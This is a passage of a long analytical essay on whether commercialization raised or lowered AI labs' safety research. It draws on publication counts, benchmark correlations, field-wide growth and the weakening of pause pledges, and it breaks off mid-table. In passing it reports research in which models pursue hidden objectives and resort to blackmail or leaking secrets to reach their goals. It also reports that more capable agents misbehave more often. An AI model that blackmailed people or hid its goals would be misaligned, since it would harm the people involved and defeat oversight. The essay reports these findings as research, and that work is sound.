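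Anthropic did continue with model organisms. In March 2025, it described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to identify that objective. Three succeeded. That year, Anthropic also published fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak secrets to achieve its goals. Delaney and colleagues had expected more research on power-seeking once models began to show it.

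The prediction about safety by design looks right so far, at least for agent foundations, a theoretical branch of it that tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers across the field in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the 2020 figure may come from only a few dozen papers. Commercial pressure can't be the whole reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long championed this research, moved away from it because it doubted that results would come in time.

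These cases show that labs started working on some of the neglected topics, but not how much of their effort went to them. Measuring that share would take a new count using the same eleven topics.

### From harms in use to model testing

Delaney and colleagues covered only 31 months and left out research on products already in use, so their study can't show whether labs shifted away from it. Strauss and colleagues looked for such a shift in 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They identified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research and used a language model to sort them into eight categories.

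After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues report that 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. (Their adjusted counts give 16.7%, or 255 of 1,527, and 12.2%, or 438 of 3,578.) Their criticism is about which safety problems the companies chose.

Company papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation increased quickly, while attention to ethics and bias faded until, by their account, it came only from universities. They also searched all 9,439 papers, not just the safety ones, for terms related to eight high-risk uses and problems. The table shows five of the eight, with percentages calculated from their adjusted counts.

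| Area | Company papers | Share of company papers | University papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Accuracy (false statements, coding errors) | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| All eight areas | 67 | 4% | 217 | 6% |

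Of these five areas, only accuracy made up a clearly larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. Customers also notice accuracy most directly, since a coding assistant that invents functions is a bad product. Without accuracy, the total falls to about 3% of the companies' papers, compared with about 5% for the universities.

The keyword search was crude. Its terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper about chatbots giving patients bad advice if none of those words appeared in the title or abstract. Many of the papers it found weren't about risk, and only 26% of the medical ones and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research.

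Research that tests models also overlaps with research on how they are used. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the testing papers, and the models classified 15% to 35% of them as dealing substantially with products in use. Each paper could have only one category, so several papers on flattery and persuasion were counted under alignment. Some of the apparent move away from harms to users may therefore result from how the papers were categorized.

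### Gaps in the company data

The best-known omission is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues noticed that it seemed to be missing, since it had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Their data included an earlier version, but without the paper's citations. Including them would hardly change the number of papers, but adding 13,000 citations to OpenAI's total of 17,709 would raise it by 73%, with all of the increase in work on human feedback.

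Another 92 papers had no abstract, so the language model judged them from little more than their titles. The researchers also didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Google accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers because the category "Google DeepMind" combines DeepMind with the rest of Google. An average for the five companies therefore mostly reflects Google, and a change at Anthropic or OpenAI, with just over 60 papers each, would barely affect it.

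For most institutions, the data include only papers that mention terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". In 2020, a lot of safety research involved game-playing programs and simulated robots. A paper like DeepMind's 2017 one about teaching a robot to do a backflip wouldn't have qualified. As the labs turned to language models, more of the kind of safety research they were already doing included these terms, which could make alignment research appear to grow faster than it did.

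Strauss and colleagues reported that the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suspect that secrecy and the lab's move from pure research toward building Gemini both contributed. But publications also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbots to protect, so secrecy at the labs can't explain those declines. The database may have been slow to add recent papers, in which case part of DeepMind's decline isn't real either.

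### Commercial incentives or existential risk?

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the companies' choice of topics. One is that companies prefer research that improves their products and avoid findings that could hurt sales or support a lawsuit. The other is the influence of people worried about existential risk, who see the model itself as the source of danger and care more about a future catastrophe than about present harms.

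Both explanations predict more work on alignment and testing and less on bias, so the main finding doesn't favor either. Topics that serve only one of the motives are better evidence. The companies' interest in accuracy supports the commercial explanation, as does Google DeepMind's large number of papers on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues connect to selling secure cloud services. Anthropic's record is harder to explain that way, because interpretability has only indirect commercial value and research on whether models might be conscious has even less.

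The near absence of work on control in 2024 is weak evidence for the commercial explanation, because the topic may simply have been too new. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper from anywhere that explicitly used the idea.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted keywords in OpenAI's web articles and publications from 2015 to 2025. Safety and risk dominated, and ethics was marginal throughout, including the years when OpenAI was a nonprofit without products. The count could miss relevant work, since a paper can be about bias without using the word "ethics". But it suggests that OpenAI had little ethics research to abandon, which weakens the claim that commerce pushed ethics aside there.

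OpenAI may have begun its research on harms in use because it had a product. Before it had customers, it had few real cases of misuse to study. Strauss and colleagues cite a report on lessons about safety and misuse as an example of the company's early interest in the subject, but that report dates from March 2022, almost two years after the API opened.

Product incentives probably influenced what the companies published, most clearly at Google. Showing that these incentives changed what they published would require a comparison with earlier research, which neither study has. Delaney and colleagues' data begin after OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, and Strauss and colleagues' data begin only five months before it did.

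### When a safety score measures capability

Even a paper on a recognized safety topic may add little to safety if it measures success with a test that any stronger model would pass. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common such tests are. They use the title term to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers gave dozens of language models a general capability score by combining each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, with more weight on the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. The researchers treated correlations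 below 0.4 as low.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers people prefer (two tests) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in scalable oversight research (two tests) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
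| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. Their paper includes the argument that training on people's preferences amounts to "business alignment", since many of those preferences are about tasks such as writing code or summarizing documents. It also describes how ordinary research can come to count as safety work because a well-known safety team did it, a company wants good publicity, or a researcher wants a grant.

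Sometimes the result depends on how researchers score a test. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, has two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and a lower Brier score is better. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

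Human feedback was the labs' largest topic, and scores on tests of preferred answers rise with capability. Companies neglected bias, where greater capability brought no clear improvement. On this evidence, a lab that relied on better models to fix bias would leave it unsolved.

One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues' summary of their study, objected that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so a safety score could rise with capability even if the training caused the improvement. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for other models. The study used openly available models, so its figures may not apply to the labs' own products. It also left out tests for whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, which are a large part of the labs' work on evaluations.

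Later research supports a mixed picture of how safety relates to capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether records of AI agents' actions were unsafe. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 0.16 when only the ability to recognize safe records counted. The

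second figure had been 0.85 with the first nine models, so correlations from a handful of models deserve little trust. In Anthropic's blackmail and leak scenarios, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (correlation −0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found preliminary reports that more capable agents are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave.

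*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that training agents specifically for safety reduced their vulnerability much more than greater general capability would predict. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks covered only risks that researchers had already defined, so passing today's tests is a limited achievement.

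A fairer test of a safety method compares the same model with and without it, so that improvements due to a stronger model aren't attributed to the method. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Someone sorting the labs' papers could record which ones include this comparison, to separate much of the safety progress from the effect of better models.

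## How much of the growth happened across the whole field?

Growth in the labs' safety research means little unless it is compared with growth elsewhere in the field. Suppose a lab publishes twice as many safety papers after it starts selling a product, but universities, which have no product to sell, also double their output over the same period. The same cause probably explains both increases, and commercialization may have added nothing. If the universities' output had stayed flat, the lab's doubling would be much better evidence that something about the lab had changed.

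Safety research grew outside the labs. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers across the field rose by a factor of about 2 to 8, depending mostly on how researchers defined safety.

### Safety papers at the big conferences

The most detailed series comes from the July 2026 paper *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A DeepSeek language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class is fairly narrow and centers on frontier models and misalignment.

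| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Safety papers were already increasing by an average of 83% a year between 2019 and 2023, though from only nine papers, and increased by an average of 171% a year over the next two years. The number for 2026 will be higher once it includes NeurIPS. Safety's share of all papers should change less, because it is similar at all three conferences.

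The researchers also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to safety organizations, training programs and funders on a list. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The three labs account for at most 232 papers, about 10% of the safety papers, because some may have authors from more than one lab. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. The training program MATS led the most, with 48, but the researchers credited MATS even when a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, and they applied a stricter rule to companies.

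Most of the growth came from people with no detected link to any organization or funder on the list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The number of linked papers rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%.

The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the researchers regard it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research rather than of the safety field itself. They didn't score each paper's relevance to extreme risks, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

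### Other counts of the field

A newer study, *Whose Safety?*, has a similar result for ten conferences, including the same three. It found 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold rise in two years. Both studies used DeepSeek models and similar classes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent. But *Whose Safety?* also ran a sample through a Google model, which agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either the safety or the ethics class.

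The same study shows how much the definition of safety matters. Its researchers compared their labels with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, the researchers classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. ETO's *How we define AI safety* notes that the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

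Measured growth is much slower when safety research is defined broadly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used keywords to count "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, including work on privacy, fairness and transparency. These rose from 992 in 2023 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share of all papers at the four general conferences has stayed near 8% since 2019. Papers under the narrower heading "security and safety" rose from 276 to 641.

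The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University searched even more broadly. It trained a model to find anything commonly linked to AI safety or security in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 such articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year, with an especially big jump in 2023. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest was growing too.

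Staff estimates also show growth, but less. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025, compared with his earlier estimate of 300 for 2022. Part of that doubling is because the later list includes organizations that existed in 2022 but that he had missed.

His table allows a rough correction. Organizations founded in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 staff in the 2025 total. The older ones have 386 if three that have since closed are included. If the older organizations were all the same size in 2022 as in his table, the field grew by 56% rather than 100%. Many of them were probably smaller in 2022, so the true growth was likely between 56% and 100%.

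Both staff totals are probably too low because they mainly cover organizations and research groups known for safety work. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese said he suspected safety research had grown faster at universities than at new safety organizations. That would help explain why the number of conference papers grew so much more than his head count.

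### Comparing the labs with the field

The table compares growth from 2023 to 2025. The first row uses the Future of Life Institute's count of the labs' own papers, and the last uses growth rates from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which tracks AI preprints on arXiv by type of employer.

| What was counted | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers from the three labs | 22 | 38 | 1.7-fold |
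| All papers at three conferences | 6,619 | 12,249 | 1.9-fold |
| Safety papers at the same three conferences | 101 | 744 | 7.4-fold |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) | 160 | 1,282 | 8.0-fold |
| "Security and safety" papers at six conferences (Stanford HAI) | 276 | 641 | 2.3-fold |
| "Responsible AI" papers at six conferences (Stanford HAI) | 992 | 1,521 | 1.5-fold |
| AI preprints with only industry authors, any subject | about 1,220 | about 2,590 | 2.1-fold |

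The labs' safety papers grew a little more slowly than conference papers in general and much more slowly than conference safety papers, which rose 7.4-fold. To match that rise, the labs would have needed 162 safety papers in 2025. Their safety papers did grow slightly faster than papers on "responsible AI".

The narrow counts differ from the labs' count in several ways that affect growth, so they don't establish that the labs fell far behind. The Institute's list is stricter about relevance to extreme risks. Conference classifiers include many papers on attacking language models or making them robust, and these may have multiplied faster than work on topics such as deceptive models. In *Whose Safety?*, control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for only 28 of 2,182 safety papers.

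The two counts also cover different venues. The Institute includes work that a lab posts only on its own website, while the conference studies include only papers that passed review. If safety researchers began submitting work to the big conferences that they would once have posted on a blog, the conference count would rise without any additional research.

Conference papers also appear later than papers the labs publish themselves. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, while a lab can put a finished paper on its website the same day. If the conferences run a full year behind, the labs' growth from 2023 to 2025 should be compared with the conferences' growth from 2024 to 2026. Safety papers at the conferences rose from 370 to 999 over that period, or 2.7-fold, before counting NeurIPS 2026. The delay is probably less than a year, but even a shorter one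 would remove a good part of the gap.

The field and the labs started from different shares as well. Safety's share of conference papers quadrupled from 1.5% between 2023 and 2025. A lab that already devoted more than a quarter of its papers to safety couldn't quadruple its share, because the result would exceed 100%. The field can also grow by adding institutions, while the number of labs in the comparison stays at three.

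It is fairer to compare papers linked to safety organizations and funders with the rest, because both groups came from the same conferences and went through the same classifier. From 2019 to 2026, linked papers rose from 5 to 150 and the rest from 4 to 804. The linked group mixes the labs with nonprofits, training programs and charities, so we can't tell from it what happened at the labs alone. But the researchers have published their data and code, which anyone could use to count each lab's papers by year.

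A cautious reading for now is that the labs' share of the world's published safety research has probably fallen. That could have happened because thousands of other researchers took up the subject, so it doesn't imply that the labs cut back.

Conference counts may overstate how much the field's useful research grew. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader gathered close to 4,000 papers by following citations. He judged that most were not substantive and that their writers mainly wanted publications and citations. This is one person's impression, and he was new to the field.

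### What affected everyone after 2022

Safety research was growing well before ChatGPT. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched publication databases up to 2019 and found that safety research had increased significantly since 2015, with work on explaining models' decisions contributing most. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning. Some of the later growth would therefore have happened without commercialization.

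The sharp rise in 2024 fits the timing of ChatGPT's release, since 2024 was the first conference year in which nearly all the papers were written after it. But the rise in safety papers could be largely a result of the whole field turning to language models. According to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), papers related to large language models made up around 20% of those at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML by 2024, and more than 60% at the main conferences on language processing. If every safety paper in 2024 had been about language models, safety would have been about a fifth of the language-model papers.

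Better models also gave safety researchers more to study, since a model has to be able to follow instructions before it can be tricked into following harmful ones. *Whose Safety?* found that work on attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%. The 2020 shares come from only 34 papers, but the shift is what one would expect once chatbots were in wide use.

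Money from charities had a smaller direct effect. In the July 2026 study's data, 120 papers, or about 5%, credited Open Philanthropy, by far the largest charitable funder. Ten credited the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund. Acknowledgments understate what funders do, because a grant to a training program can help someone start a career and later write papers that don't mention the grant.

Governments began employing safety researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has 50 technical staff in McAleese's table, more than any other organization, including the three labs. Stanford HAI reports that such institutes have spread to more countries. Regulation may have added demand for safety research, but the evidence is indirect. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 43% of organizations said the EU's AI Act influenced their responsible-AI practices in 2025, but those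 practices include a lot of legal and administrative work that never leads to a research paper.

All of these forces could have raised the labs' safety output even if no lab had sold a product. So could AI writing tools, which made papers easier to produce everywhere.

### When the labs caused the field's growth

The obvious way to remove the effect of common causes is to subtract the field's growth from the labs' growth, which is the idea behind difference-in-differences. The subtraction works only if the labs' commercialization didn't affect the rest of the field. If it did, the comparison contains a spillover. A hypothetical lab and a group of universities show the effect:

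| | Lab | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers before | 20 | 20 |
| Added by common causes | 10 | 10 |
| Added by the lab's commercialization | 10 | 6 |
| Safety papers after | 40 | 36 |

The lab gained 20 papers and the universities gained 16, so subtraction gives an estimated effect of 4, while the true effect on the lab was 10. If the lab's products had led to 12 extra university papers instead of 6, the estimate would be −2, and commercialization would seem to have reduced the lab's safety research when it had increased it.

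The labs could have had such an effect in several ways. They sell access to the models that outsiders test. Their employees also supervise outsiders' research, which the July 2026 study gives as a reason the labs appear on so many papers that others led. Anthropic runs a fellowship program, and OpenAI has promised grants to independent alignment researchers.

Former OpenAI staff have built other parts of the field. Some founded Anthropic, so a comparison of OpenAI with "everyone else" includes one of its own offshoots. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team became the nonprofit METR, where McAleese's table counts 31 technical safety researchers, about twice his figure for OpenAI. It is harder to establish how many of the former OpenAI staff left because of commercialization.

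A lab with money from customers and investors can also hire researchers from universities, which raises the lab's output and lowers the universities'. McAleese lists an alignment group at New York University, led by Sam Bowman, that opened in 2022 and closed in 2024. Bowman had joined Anthropic by then. In cases like this, subtracting the change in the universities' output from the change in the lab's counts the same researcher twice, once as the lab's gain and once as the university's loss, and so overstates the effect of commercialization on safety research as a whole.

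The labs' direct participation can't explain most of the field's growth. At most 232 papers had a lab author. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025, the other 512 papers from that year would still be five times the total for 2023. According to ETO's *AI safety* data, the number of English-language safety articles grew by 365% in China between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% in the United States, where the labs' fellowships, grants and former employees are concentrated. This also suggests that the growth came mostly from elsewhere, but it is only suggestive because China's total AI output was growing quickly too.

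The models themselves probably had a much larger effect, which doesn't show up in author lists. A team in Beijing or Munich can write a paper about breaking ChatGPT's safeguards without contacting OpenAI. One could estimate this effect by recording which companies' models each safety paper tests. Many outside researchers use models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, and some who studied the frontier labs' products would have studied those models instead if the products hadn't existed.

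ChatGPT is the hardest case because its release affected the whole field and was also a step in OpenAI's commercialization. It was an outside event for Google DeepMind, so it makes sense to subtract the general interest in safety that followed. But for OpenAI, that interest partly resulted from its own decision to release the product, so subtracting it would remove some of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure.

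## How could selling products raise or lower safety research?

Selling products could raise a lab's safety research by paying for more staff and computing power, or lower it by diverting them to more urgent work. Both effects can operate in the same lab, so the dispute is mostly over which is larger. Some people accept both effects. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He also defended the company's attempt to succeed commercially while making safety something that AI companies compete on, which he calls a "race to the top".

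### How products could raise it

The simplest argument that selling products increases safety research is that the revenue can fund it. OpenAI said in 2020 that income from its API would help pay for safety work, and a lab with billions in sales can afford more of it than one funded by donations. Spending on safety can rise even if its share of the budget is shrinking, as critics say it is, provided the total budget grows fast enough.

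Suppose a lab without products would spend $150 million a year, 20% of it on safety. With products, it spends $2 billion, 3% of it on safety. Safety gets $60 million instead of $30 million, even though its share is far lower. The share at which products make no difference to safety spending is

break-even share = safety spending without products ÷ total spending with products = $30 million ÷ $2 billion = 1.5%

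Above 1.5%, products have raised the lab's safety spending. The amount of safety research may have risen less, because competition between commercial labs drives up researchers' pay and chip prices. If both doubled, the $60 million would buy only what $30 million would have bought otherwise.

Anthropic defends building frontier models on the grounds that safety researchers need to study them. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month Claude went on sale, argues that the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train another by judging its answers against written principles. Anthropic says API access isn't enough because interpretability and retraining experiments require developing the models in-house. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's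 safety plans, lists a shortage of compute and a botched training run among the risks to this work.

This is a good argument for having frontier models but a weaker one for selling them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it, so it had the model for most of a year without selling it. Products matter to the argument because somebody has to pay for each larger model. The argument also applies to some topics more than others, because many outside researchers can do their work with models that anyone can download.

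Another objection is that a safety-minded lab at the frontier makes the race faster. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023 and promised to make every effort to keep its research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it. Counting safety researchers can't settle this disagreement, because a lab could double its safety research and still leave the world worse off if it also brought dangerous models forward by two years.

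Customers may also pay for safety research indirectly, by preferring models that behave well. Anthropic divides its safety work into "alignment capabilities", which develops methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. It acknowledges that the methods are often economically valuable but argues that RLHF was real safety research, partly because later safety methods built on it. It also suggests that developers will invest more in safety if they see it makes models more useful.

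Critics could accept that last point but read it less favorably, as a sign that a company funds safety research where it also improves the product. Anthropic's two categories, alignment capabilities and alignment science, offer a way to test this. Customer demand should increase work on alignment capabilities, but it gives a company much less reason to fund alignment science, which might show that its methods don't work. If alignment science grew just as fast, the company must have had some reason besides customer demand to fund it.

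A company can also make safety work a condition of launching a product. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. In assessing its own policy, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous material in users' messages and the model's answers. The company activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Few customers would have asked for a bioweapons filter, so demand for reliability is unlikely to explain this work.

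OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws can create work for safety staff, but a lab can publish a framework without doing much new research.

Finally, a reputation for safety may help a lab recruit, and Leike's and Schulman's moves to Anthropic are consistent with this. But competition for safety talent increases the total amount of safety research only if it draws in people who would otherwise have done other work.

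### How products could lower it

The best-known accusation came from Leike, who said on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that safety culture and processes had taken a backseat to "shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). He also said that his Superalignment team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that its research was getting harder to do, The Decoder reported.

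Leike was in a good position to know, and the reporting on OpenAI's 20% pledge supports him. A Lawfare article went further, concluding that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. But one team's experience is limited evidence for that conclusion, and the team's shortage of compute may have come partly from the power struggle after Altman's firing. Anthropic was already selling Claude when Leike joined, which suggests that he objected to OpenAI's priorities more than to selling products.

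In October 2026, David Robinson complained more directly about launches. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

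Robinson also criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also called the culture broken in an NPR interview (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). But the practice also gives researchers real cases of misuse that they wouldn't otherwise have. If both points are right, selling products should shift research time toward harms that have already happened and away from those that haven't.

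Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 9, 2026 over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), so the concern is not limited to people who resign. They are warning that safety work may not keep up, which could be true even if the safety team is growing. Amodei similarly wrote that month that investing in risk prevention wasn't enough and that labs also had to slow the growth of capabilities.

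Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. Evaluators employed elsewhere could add a good deal of safety work that Anthropic's head count would not include.

Competition can affect when safety work happens as well as how much is done. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, too late to warn of dangers during that period. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, so its rivals may be no better. Counting safety tests would not reveal such delays, because a late test counts the same as an early one.

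The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, makes the strongest charge about launches. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with shipping a model. One example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's own rules this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and treats the release as an evasion. Because the group looks for violations, it is more likely to find them than launches quietly delayed for safety, so its examples can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

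### The weakened pledges

In 2024, leading AI companies promised to set limits on the risk they would tolerate. According to ITPro, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those limits. Two years later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors did.

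Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the companies publish their frameworks, so readers can check the changes themselves.

Anthropic's retreat from a safety commitment is the best documented. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors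 are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

This nearly confirms what critics say about races. Hassabis has also warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But competition isn't the same as commercialization, and a nonprofit with nothing to sell would face the same choice about pausing if it believed it had to stay at the frontier. Products probably make the pressure worse, because a company that paused would also lose customers and investors.

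Williams and Freund's account in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* suggests that the new version was only partly a retreat. The old pledge already had an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the policy's second version so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards already in place but weakened the promise of stronger ones, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, to a recommendation for the whole industry.

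Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new public reporting that came with them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote more bluntly that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it was better to break them openly than to do so silently.

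Dropping a promise to pause weakens a company's incentive to fund safety research, though it doesn't directly change any measure of that research. Suppose a safeguard is three months from completion and each month of delay costs $500 million in sales. If the company has to wait for the safeguard before launching, finishing it on time is worth $1.5 billion. If the company can launch anyway, it loses that reason to hire more safety researchers and has only weaker ones, such as reputation.

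Anthropic's partial replacement is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades its own progress. Several goals involve new research, including "moonshot" projects on information security and a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. The goals aren't binding. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the goals. That would have made them harder to abandon and given outsiders a number to track.

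### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the evidence cited in this debate could mean that selling products raises safety research or that it lowers it. Safety research at a commercial lab may grow because of its products, or despite them because the whole field is growing. Its share of the budget may fall whether products help or hurt, and nobody outside the labs knows how far that share would have to fall for products to have reduced safety research overall.

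Timing could be more informative. If sales pay for safety research, it should grow in the months and years after revenue does. If launches compete with it for compute and staff, safety teams should lose both just before a big release and may recover afterward. OpenAI reviewed the Superalignment team's compute every quarter, so it probably has records that could show either pattern.

Secrecy about capabilities research is also ambiguous evidence of commercial pressure. A lab may hide this research to protect its sales, but Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish such work because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Withholding safety findings is better evidence, especially if the findings embarrass the lab and would be safe to release.

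In the table, "higher" and "lower" mean compared with the same lab without products.

| Measure | If products raise safety research | If products lower it | Fits both |
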